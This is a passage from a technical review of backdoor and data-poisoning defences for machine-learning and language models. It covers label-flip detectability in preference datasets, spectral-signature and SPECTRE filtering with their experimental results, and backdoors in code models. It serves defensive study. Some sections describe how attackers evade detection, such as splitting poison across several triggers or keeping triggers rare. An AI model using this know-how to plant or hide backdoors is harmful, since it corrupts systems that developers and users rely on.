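A hidden backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing one to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see. They adapt a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each of the three questions looks like a random one, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right answer, even if the program fails on x + y itself.

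This works because the answer at one input is related by addition to the answers at random other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models that predict quantities close to linear or polynomial functions of the input, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method doesn't require trusting or inspecting the model, but the model must be accurate on average. Randomized smoothing, an earlier defence, instead averages the model's answers at inputs close to the one in question, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the answers throughout that neighbourhood.

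The guarantee rests on an assumption about the true answers, and some such assumption is provably necessary. It has no obvious counterpart for language models. If the reward of a response were a linear function of its features, a defender could in principle check a reward model at random points and combine the results. But the defender would have to write responses with the required feature vectors, and no theorem shows that human preferences are linear in any known set of features.

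### Recovering the trigger rule from observations

Until recently, it was an open question whether an attacker who can only poison data could also hide a backdoor cryptographically. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this is impossible when the trigger rule enters training only through labels.

Let V be the rule, so that V(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker labels m inputs with V and pairs the triggered ones with a bad response and the others with normal ones. Training on this dataset S produces a model. Let h(x) = 1 if the trained model gives the bad response to x and 0 if it doesn't. Then h predicts V(x), and its error rate is exactly the backdoor's error rate. The attacker's training procedure is therefore an algorithm that learns V from m labelled examples.

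If the backdoor works, a defender with m labelled observations of their own can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule equally well. This also means that if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels. A secret key makes no difference, because it affects the weights only through the labels. The result extends to preference data if the attacker's pairs can be computed efficiently from examples labelled with V.

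The proof requires that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work, and that nothing else about training depends on V. So it doesn't cover poisoned text that the attacker has optimised against the rule, or the cryptographic backdoors, which rely on tampered random numbers and hand-written functions.

In the main experiment, Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 random whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. In the simple version, one secret position had weight 1 and the rest had weight 0. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The defender fine-tuned the same model on an equal number of labelled examples to detect the trigger.

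The table gives the accuracy on new inputs, averaged over the four models. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Triggered examples | Simple rule, attacker | Simple rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For the simple rule, the attacker and defender improve together. For the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. This version is hard for gradient-based training, but with only 16 numbers it doesn't have the security of real cryptography.

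Three published text backdoors, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, showed the same pattern. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

These defenders all started with up to 10,000 inputs already marked as triggered, plus others marked as normal. Someone who only suspects a backdoor has no inputs marked this way, and full access to the weights doesn't supply them. An attacker can also make triggers rare enough that testing seldom finds one. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the theorem covers only reconstruction.

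Another experiment measured how many examples a defender needed when it had to collect observations itself instead of receiving labels. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and recorded how the backdoored model responded to them. With one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000. The search also relied on knowing the bad response, which was always the same sentence.

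Once an incident has revealed the bad response, a defender who holds the training data may be able to learn the rule faster by searching the data for that response. If the response is distinctive, the search would find the attacker's examples, which contain the triggered inputs needed to learn the rule. If the attacker flipped preference labels instead, there may be no such response to search for.

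## Measurements of ordinary preference and instruction data

The clean data in a dataset affects how hard poison is to find. Label flips are hard to find if honest annotators often disagree, and an unusual representation is weak evidence of poison if many clean examples are unusual too. Researchers have measured both annotator disagreement and how common unusual representations are in public datasets with no known poisoning.

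### Agreement between annotators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments behind two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of them. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, and they disagreed on 24%. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

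Most of the disagreement was about taste or unclear prompts. Zhang and colleagues classified examples by hand and found that response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. Refusals on safety grounds, which an attacker might well target, contributed to 16% of the disagreements in MultiPref.

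Agreement between annotators varies with the task. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response, and all five gave the same label only about 25% of the time.

Published datasets can look more consistent than the annotators were. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They calculated it after keeping the three judgments per pair that agreed best and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely. This filtering partly protects against a single corrupt annotator, but a defender can't use the resulting kappa to estimate normal disagreement in raw labels.

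Annotators also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 comparisons in one dataset and 35.7% of 673 in another. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Less consistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Corrections such as rDPO don't account for this pattern, because they assume that labels flip at random.

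An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that defenders would catch few label flips by showing annotators their recorded choices. Fifty participants chose between responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. The page showed one response at a time, so a check that displayed both might work better.

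### Audits of recorded labels

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to audit HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. The model compared each pair with a similar one whose label seemed to conflict with it, and classified 14.9% of 1,490 random training pairs as wrongly labelled. The rate for random test pairs was 18.4%.

Judges often disagree about which labels are wrong. Song and colleagues had three AI models from different companies judge suspicious test pairs, and all three agreed on only 48% of them. One model alone confirmed 191 errors, but all three confirmed only 38 of these.

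Other audits use a reward model and count a label as doubtful if the rejected response gets the higher score. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did this for several open datasets. *RLTHF* (2025) used reward models trained on the same labels it was checking. *Helpful or Safe?* scored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, with two general reward models and a third scorer trained to judge safety.

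| Dataset | Checker | Labels the checker disagreed with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training set | AI judge | 14.9% | Song and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Reward model trained on the same labels | 25% | *RLTHF* |
| HH-RLHF | 50 human participants | 43.9% | Wu |
| TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer | Independent reward model | 20–30% | Djuhera and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, 500 pairs | Two general reward models | 27.0% and 25.4% | *Helpful or Safe?* |
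| UltraFeedback, same 500 pairs | Safety scorer | 54.8% | *Helpful or Safe?* |

Switching from a general scorer to a safety scorer doubled the apparent error rate on the same 500 pairs. Results also vary by topic. Djuhera and colleagues found fewer conflicts in a dataset of programming answers, perhaps because mistakes in code are easier to see.

Individually scored responses, which resemble instruction data, also contain errors that reviewers approved. HelpSteer2 has 8,433 responses with the top helpfulness score. Song and colleagues paired some of these with similar low-scoring responses and asked the AI judge whether the two had the same flaw. The judge found a shared flaw in 4 of 70 randomly chosen pairs, and in 18 of 70 pairs where their method had flagged the high-scoring response as suspicious. The flaws included invented citations and wrong dates.

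The annotation-software company Argilla found a larger fault in UltraFeedback by sorting the examples by score and reading them. Some responses had the highest possible score, 10, but a very negative written critique. The company traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. Nobody had planted these errors. Hugging Face had already trained its Zephyr model on the dataset when Argilla found them.

### Label flips among honest disagreement

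Suppose a defender compares every label with the majority view, perhaps estimated by a reward model, and honest labels disagree with it 30% of the time. An attacker now flips 1% of the pairs at random. Of the untouched pairs, 30% still disagree with the majority. Of the flipped pairs, 70% disagree, because their labels agreed before the flip. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.304.

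Disagreement rises only from 30% to 30.4%, and a pair whose label disagrees with the majority has a 0.007/0.304 = 2.3% chance of being poisoned. If the attacker flips only labels that agreed with the majority, disagreement rises to 31% and the chance that a disagreeing pair is poisoned rises to 3.2%.

Detecting errors instead of disagreement would help only a little. If 14.9% of honest labels are wrong and the attacker flips 1% of all labels at random, a perfect error detector would flag 15.6% of the dataset, and about 5.5% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

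Testing whether the dataset contains any poison takes a lot of data. If honest labels disagree at rate p and the attacker flips a share ε at random, the disagreement rate rises by ε(1 − 2p). Chance variation in the rate is about √(p(1 − p)/n) for n pairs. To keep false alarms and missed attacks to 5% each, the rise must be about 3.3 times the chance variation, which requires

n ≈ 10.8 · p(1 − p) / [ε(1 − 2p)]².

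For p = 30% and ε = 1%, that is about 142,000 pairs, slightly fewer than the 160,800 in the HH-RLHF training set. Halving ε to 0.5% quadruples the number to about 570,000. If the clean rate is 43.9%, as in Wu's comparison, detecting even a 1% attack takes 1.8 million pairs.

These numbers assume that the defender knows the clean rate exactly. An error of 0.4 percentage points in that rate could look like an attack. If the defender instead estimates the rate from a separate, trusted dataset, each of the two datasets needs about 284,000 pairs. The 14.9% error rate for HH-RLHF is based on 1,490 pairs and has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.7-point increase that flipping 1% of the labels would cause.

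Training a model on the data doesn't remove the need for a reference. When Wu randomly flipped 10% of the HH-RLHF labels, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Statistical tests could detect a drop this small only with several trained models or a comparison with data known to be clean.

### Variance in language-model representations

The theorems on means and covariances work best when clean points have similar variance in every direction. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) measured how far language models' representations of words in English sentences depart from this. The table shows how many principal components, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix ordered by variance, account for 90% of the total variance.

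| Model | Dimensions | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |

If all 4,096 directions had equal variance, it would take 3,687 of them to hold 90% of the total. In the middle layers of Pythia and Qwen, a single direction holds at least that share. No single direction holds that much in Llama, but 35 directions hold half of the variance in its last layer. On average, each of these 35 has about 116 times the variance of each remaining direction.

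The bounded-covariance theorem still applies, because any finite dataset has a largest variance σ² in any direction, but its error bound, of order σ√ε, becomes weak. If the average variance per direction is 1 and ε is 0.5%, the bound is 0.07 when all directions have equal variance, but at least 0.54 in Llama's last layer and at least 4.3 in Pythia's middle layer.

Uneven variance also makes it harder to find poison using the top eigenvector. In Pythia's middle layer, the top direction has at least 37,000 times the average variance of the others. A poisoned group making up 0.5% of the data would have to lie about 2,700 standard deviations away along an average direction to add as much variance. The top eigenvector would therefore reflect the model's ordinary behaviour, and a filter designed for equal variance would delete clean points, as Anderson and Phillips found with word vectors. Rescaling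 the data to equalise the variance requires an estimate of the clean covariance, which the poison may have distorted.

### Massive activations and heavy tails

Li and Subramani found that the collapse to a single direction coincides with a few very large coordinates. The largest value was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B's middle layers, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard definition of such massive activations, which requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as present in every model examined so far, but also mentions a 1.4-billion-parameter model that another group trained without the usual outliers.

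Massive activations occur in fixed coordinates and mainly at certain tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that their direction barely changes between inputs or between later layers. The last layer can also have outlier dimensions, which take extreme values for most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links these dimensions to the prediction of common words.

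A large value that is the same for every example shifts the mean without adding variance, but if only some examples have it, they can look like outliers. Suppose a defender represents each response by the activations at its last token, and one coordinate is 1,000 for the 1% of responses that end in a particular token and close to zero for the rest. The coordinate's standard deviation is then about 100, so the 1% lie about 10 standard deviations from the mean. Gaussian data would almost never include such points, so a filter that assumes Gaussian data would remove them all, even if they differed from other responses only in their final punctuation mark.

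### Honest minorities as outliers

Ordinary datasets also contain groups as small as an attacker's share. In HelpSteer3-Preference, about 170 of the 40,476 pairs (0.4%) are in Indonesian and about 90 (0.2%) involve Bash, based on the percentages Wang and colleagues report. These figures don't measure how far apart the groups lie in representation space. But if the Indonesian pairs lay 20 standard deviations from the others, they would raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 2.7, as would the same number of poisoned pairs at that distance. A mixture of languages, topics and sources is also not a single Gaussian, even if each group is close to one.

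Song and colleagues measured how isolated each HH-RLHF prompt was from similar prompts. The most isolated prompts had wrong labels about as often as the rest (1.8% against 1.7%, counting only errors their audit confirmed), so isolation was not a sign of error. The researchers exempted the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion. This protects rare topics, but it would also protect poisoned examples with unusual prompts.

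Their filter still removed many good labels. Of the 8,344 training pairs it deleted, the AI judge had cleared 4,969 (60%). Yet training on the remaining data slightly improved test accuracy, from 68.45% to 68.79%.

Gradients didn't separate the two groups cleanly either. Early in DPO training, 56.7% of the pairs with confirmed errors had gradients that opposed the model's overall direction of change, but so did 37.0% of the clean pairs.

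Removing more data can give worse results. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, removed the pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety from a set of about 102,000. The smaller of their two reward models scored 92.3 on safety with no pairs removed, 94.2 with 4% removed, and 93.4 with 10% removed. They attribute the decline to the loss of rare but informative borderline cases. Removing annotators can have a larger effect. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

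### Undetected poison in the baseline

These measurements can't establish that the data were clean, because they count any undetected poison as ordinary data. If someone had flipped 1% of the HH-RLHF labels before release, the audits would have included those flips in the normal error rate, and a test calibrated on that rate would miss a similar attack. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, notes that there is no ground truth for which preference labels are correct. It therefore judges each method by the model trained on the cleaned data, so its results don't measure how much poison the method removed.

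Reading a random sample helps only if readers recognise poison when they see it. If they do, finding none among 1,490 random pairs would show with 95% confidence that poison made up less than about 0.2% of the dataset. HH-RLHF could still contain up to about 320 poisoned pairs. Readers can't recognise a label flip on sight, so the sample gives no such limit for flips.

A trusted reference dataset would avoid the problem only if its honest annotators behaved like those who labelled the suspect data. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's annotators mostly gave firm preferences, while another company's annotators, who labelled the multilingual pairs, more often judged the responses nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A defender who used one group as the reference for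 the other would find a large difference even without an attack.

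## Experiments on image classifiers with spectral detection

Methods for finding poison in language-model data grew out of experiments on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A backdoored classifier puts any picture that contains the trigger into a target class chosen by the attacker. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) adapted the variance methods of robust statistics to find the training pictures that plant such a backdoor. The paper also tested robust training methods, a family that includes Sever, but they did not reliably identify the poisoned pictures.

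### The spectral signature algorithm

The algorithm needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. It then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the training images labelled with one class and record the representation of each from a late layer of the network.
3. Subtract the class's mean from these representations and find the top singular vector v of the resulting table. This is the same direction as the top eigenvector of the class's covariance matrix.
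4. Give each image the score ((h − μ)·v)², where h is its representation and μ the class mean.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the upper limit on poison.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other class, then train a new classifier from scratch on the remaining data.

The filter algorithm stops when the variance looks normal, but this method always deletes the same number of images, so a defender can't use it to confirm that a dataset is clean. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran it on a standard image dataset with no poison, and it flagged 15% of the images.

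The method uses a trained network's representations because training amplifies the trigger. Suppose some pictures of trucks are labelled "deer" and contain a pixel of an unusual colour. The pixel is the best available clue to the wrong label, so the network learns to respond strongly to it. When Tran and colleagues applied the algorithm to the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

### The variance that poison adds

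Within one class, let the clean representations have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the poisoned ones mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, and let Δ = μ₁ − μ₂. The overall mean is (1 − ε)μ₁ + εμ₂, so the clean mean differs from it by εΔ and the poisoned mean by −(1 − ε)Δ.

Measured around the overall mean, the spread of the clean examples is Σ₁ + ε²ΔΔᵀ, and that of the poisoned examples is Σ₂ + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the two by their shares gives the covariance of the whole class:

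Σ = (1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last coefficient follows from (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε). The last term is the spectral signature. Along the line joining the two means, it equals the ε(1 − ε)D² given earlier.

The lemma of Tran and colleagues states when the top eigenvector is close enough to that line. Suppose ε is below one half and both groups have variance at most σ² in every direction. If

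‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff on the distance from the overall mean along v separates the groups. Less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it.

The proof bounds the variance along v from below and above. The variance is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² because v is the direction of largest variance, and the formula for Σ shows that it is at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)². When ε is small, these bounds and the lemma's condition imply that (v·Δ)² is at least about 5σ²/ε, so the two means are at least about 2.2σ/√ε apart along v. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given variance, says that at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from its own mean. A cutoff between the means can therefore separate the two groups except for at most a fraction ε of each.

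For a fixed number of poisoned examples, the required gap grows with the size of the dataset:

| Poisoned examples | All examples | ε | Gap that the lemma requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25,000 | 1% | √600 ≈ 24 standard deviations |
| 250 | 2.5 million | 0.01% | √60,000 ≈ 245 standard deviations |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so poison much closer to the clean data may still be detectable. If both groups follow bell curves and the defender knows the right direction, a gap of about 5 standard deviations separates 1% poison to the lemma's standard. Finding the direction requires a larger gap, but still a smaller one than the lemma requires. If the clean data have equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, the top eigenvector starts to carry information about the direction at a gap of about 6 standard deviations for the smaller dataset and 20 for the larger, according to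 the threshold of Baik and colleagues.

Because poison is rare, the lemma also guarantees only that most examples beyond the cutoff are poisoned. Nearly half of them could be clean.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To poison a target class, they added 250 or 500 images from another class, each with a small mark and the target class's label. They then trained a residual network, a standard type of image classifier, and applied the algorithm to representations from its second-to-last block.

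The experiments covered 18 combinations of classes and marks. With 250 poisoned images, the algorithm removed all of the poison in nine cases and left 57 images in the worst. With 500, it never left more than seven. After retraining, the classifier put marked test images in the target class at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a classifier trained on clean data did. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93.1%. The 57 leftover images were too few to keep the backdoor working, and its success rate fell from 74.2% to 2%.

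The lemma does not explain this success. For two of the attacks, Tran and colleagues report how far the poison moved the class mean and how widely the clean representations spread. With 500 poisoned images in a class of 5,500, their figures imply gaps between the clean and poisoned means of about 4.0 and 5.6 standard deviations, measured along the direction in which clean representations vary most, but the lemma requires 8.1. Its finite-sample version also requires on the order of d·log(n)/ε examples, which is around 700,000 for 4,096 dimensions, 5,000 images and 5% poison, ignoring constants.

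To test whether more varied clean images could hide the poison, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets". The algorithm still removed every poisoned image from that class in all eight runs. But the merged class had only two kinds of animal, and instruction data cover far more varied subjects.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, repeated the test with much more poison, using 1%, 5% and 10% of the whole training set instead of a share of one class. The AUROC (the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one) fell from 0.934 to 0.811 to 0.545. Random guessing would give 0.5. Part of the fall occurred because Tamang ranked images within each class and then compared the ranks across all ten classes. With this method, even perfect separation would give only about 0.96, 0.85 and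 0.78.

Tamang does not explain the collapse at 10%, but the formulas above suggest a reason. At that level the target class contains 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned images, so ε is one half, which the lemma excludes. The overall mean then lies midway between the two groups, and the squared distance from it is about the same for both.

### SPECTRE and whitening

A more practical weakness is that the spectral signature algorithm can miss small amounts of poison. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) reproduced the CIFAR-10 set-up with pictures of trucks labelled as deer. The algorithm failed with roughly 64 to 256 poisoned images, which were enough to plant a backdoor. With 125, the backdoor worked on 63% of test images, and the algorithm removed none of the poison.

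The cause was uneven variance. Suppose the clean images in a class have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and 5% of the images are poison displaced by 8 along the second. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 8², or about 3, to the variance along the second direction, raising it to about 4. The top eigenvector still points along the first direction, where poisoned and clean images look alike.

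Whitening rescales the data so that clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the clean mean and covariance, it replaces each representation h with

Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).

In the example, this reduces the first variance from 100 to 1 and leaves the second at 4, so the top eigenvector now points towards the poison. The estimates must exclude the poison's influence, because whitening with the ordinary covariance of all the data would set every variance to 1, including the one the poison raised, and erase the signature.

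SPECTRE therefore proceeds in four steps:

1. Project the representations of the target class onto their top k principal components.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance with the robust method of Diakonikolas and colleagues.
3. Whiten all the data with these estimates.
4. Score each example by quantum entropy and delete 1.5 times as many examples as the upper limit on poison.

The projection is necessary because the robust covariance theorem requires so many examples in high dimensions. Even in 50 dimensions, with ε = 5%, it requires a million examples, ignoring constants, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. The theorem motivates the estimator, but the evidence that the estimator works on this data is experimental.

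No single k suited every attack. If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction in which the poison differs. If k is too large, the projection can include directions in which the clean data have heavy tails, which mislead the robust estimate. One attack with 31 poisoned images needed a k of at least 85, while another with 500 needed 55 or less.

SPECTRE chooses k without knowing which images are poisoned. For each k, it makes a trial deletion, estimates the covariance from the remaining images, uses that estimate to whiten the whole class and calculates the average score. It keeps the k with the highest average, since poison should stand out most when the estimate excludes it. Across the attacks, this removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed k of 100 removed 86.8% on average but only 4% in the worst case.

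Hayase and colleagues also measured how much whitening contributed. Of 250 poisoned images with a single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed 131 without whitening, 203 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance and 249 when it used the robust covariance. Of 125 poisoned images with faint striped patterns, it removed 0, 0 and 124.

### Quantum entropy scores

After whitening, the defender could score examples along the top eigenvector alone, but this can miss poison in other directions. The defender could instead use total squared distance from the mean, but this adds up chance variation from every direction, which can hide poisoned examples that differ from the rest in only one.

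Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, proposed a compromise, the method that did well on word vectors in Anderson and Phillips's tests. It uses a matrix U that represents a set of perpendicular directions with weights adding up to 1. For data with covariance Σ, U maximises

α·tr(UΣ) + S(U), where S(U) = −tr(U log U).

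The first term is larger when U puts its weight on directions of high variance. The second, the quantum entropy, is larger when U spreads the weight over many directions. The constant α sets the balance, and the solution is

U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ).

An example x receives the score (x − μ)ᵀU(x − μ). At α = 0, the score is the squared distance from the mean μ divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection of x − μ onto the top eigenvector.

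SPECTRE rescales the exponent so that a direction with variance λ receives weight proportional to exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)), where λ₁ is the largest variance. It sets α = 4 in all its experiments, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with the clean variance of 1. A direction with half the top direction's excess variance gets about 7 times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

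The table shows how many poisoned images remained under three scores. "Triggers" is the number of different single-pixel marks among the poisoned images.

| Poisoned images | Triggers | Squared distance | Quantum entropy, α = 4 | Top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 250 | 2 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 62 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The top eigenvector did badly in the first row even though there was only one trigger. The poisoned images varied widely in many directions, which turned the eigenvector about 36 degrees away from the line between the two means. The lemma assumes limited variance in both groups, which largely rules out this problem.

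### Poison spread over several directions

An attacker can weaken the signature by making the poison less uniform. Suppose the poison consists of m equal groups, each displaced by a distance D along its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular. Along any one of them, only a share ε/m of the data is displaced. Replacing ε with ε/m in the earlier formula gives the added variance in that direction:

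(ε/m)(1 − ε/m)D² ≈ εD²/m.

Splitting the poison into m groups divides the variance added in each direction by about m, and each group must lie √m times as far away to make up for this. With 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,250 and a displacement of 10 standard deviations, one group adds 4.5 to the variance. Three groups add about 1.6 each, and ten add about 0.5 each. Even if the top eigenvector aligned with one group, the others would have almost no projection on it.

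The squared distance of each poisoned example from the mean still rises by D², whichever direction it moves in, but this increase is harder to notice in higher dimensions. For whitened Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions, squared distances average 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, so an increase of 100 is barely visible. In 50 dimensions, the standard deviation is 10 and the same increase is obvious. This is another reason for SPECTRE to project the data first.

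Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned truck pictures into one, two or three groups, each with its own trigger. The backdoor's success rate is the share of marked test images that the classifier put in the target class.

| Triggers | Poisoned images | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE | Success, no defence | Success after spectral signatures | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
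| 1 | 500 | 471 | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 250 | 103 | 249 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 0 | 122 | 63% | 83% | 0% |
| 2 | 500 | 172 | 495 | 99% | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | 250 | 9 | 237 | 89% | 82% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 125 | 0 | 118 | 11% | 14% | 0% |
| 3 | 500 | 147 | 486 | 99% | 97% | 0% |
| 3 | 250 | 0 | 241 | 91% | 37% | 0% |
| 3 | 125 | 0 | 122 | 62% | 35% | 0% |

The counts of poisoned images removed are more reliable than the attack success rates, because Hayase and colleagues retrained only once for each defence and attack. With three triggers and 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed none of them, yet the attack success rate fell from 91% to 37%, so chance differences between training runs can evidently be large.

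Detection depended on the type of trigger as well as the number of images. When the trigger was a faint striped pattern instead of a pixel, spectral signatures removed only 19 of 500 poisoned images, although there was just one group, while SPECTRE removed 493. In tests of clean-label poison, SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image whenever the attack succeeded more than 10% of the time without a defense.

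SPECTRE did less well on other pairs of classes. Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-trigger and three-trigger attacks on nine more pairs. With one trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 118 poisoned images for every pair when there were 125, and at least 493 when there were 500. With three triggers and 125 poisoned images, it removed fewer than half for five of the nine pairs. For dogs labelled as cats, it removed only one of the 125, and the backdoor still worked on 67% of test images. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer, in which case no rescaling of the later layer's output would separate them.

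Results also varied between datasets. Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE caught 78% to 100% of the poison in 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, but none in four of nine attacks on a dataset of German traffic signs.

### Class labels, known targets and large classes

Class labels made it possible to examine each class separately, and the poison was much less rare within the target class. The 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 were only 0.5% of the dataset but 4.8% of that class. Examining the target class alone reduces the gap required by the lemma's formula from about 35 standard deviations to 11. It also removes the differences between classes from the clean variance. A deer looks much more like other deer than like a truck, so mislabelled trucks stand out among the deer. A set of general instructions and responses has no comparable labels.

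Class labels help less when the poison already resembles the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test with 100 poisoned images among 800. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images, even when the defender knew the target class.

Knowing the target class also reduces how much clean data is deleted. If the limit on poison is 250 images, the algorithm deletes 375 from each class it examines. Applied to all ten classes, it would delete 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 would be clean. SPECTRE can often identify the target class by running its procedure on each class and picking the one with the highest average score. In the main experiments, this method picked the right class for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time without a defence.

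Each class had 5,000 images, which was enough for SPECTRE to estimate the covariance in a few dozen dimensions well enough to be useful. A defender who sorted instruction data into narrow topics to imitate classes might have only a few hundred examples per topic.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, applied the method to models that generate names for functions in source code. One dataset had about 490,000 Java functions. Because a name is a sequence of words, they had no class labels to sort the examples by, so they computed a single covariance matrix for the whole training set. The top singular vector was often not enough, so they scored each example by the length of its projection onto the top ten. A later paper, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), continued to adapt the image method to code.

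Choosing a representation also became a problem. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi compared the encoder output, which summarises the whole input, with the context vectors, which hold the information the model uses to generate each word. The table shows the share of poison removed from the Java data when the trigger was a fixed line of code and the attacker's target was one particular name.

| Model | Poison | Encoder output | Context vectors |
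|---|---|---|---|
| Reads code as a sequence of tokens | 1% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Reads code as a sequence of tokens | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads code as a syntax tree | 1% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Reads code as a syntax tree | 5% | 17.6% | 96.9% |

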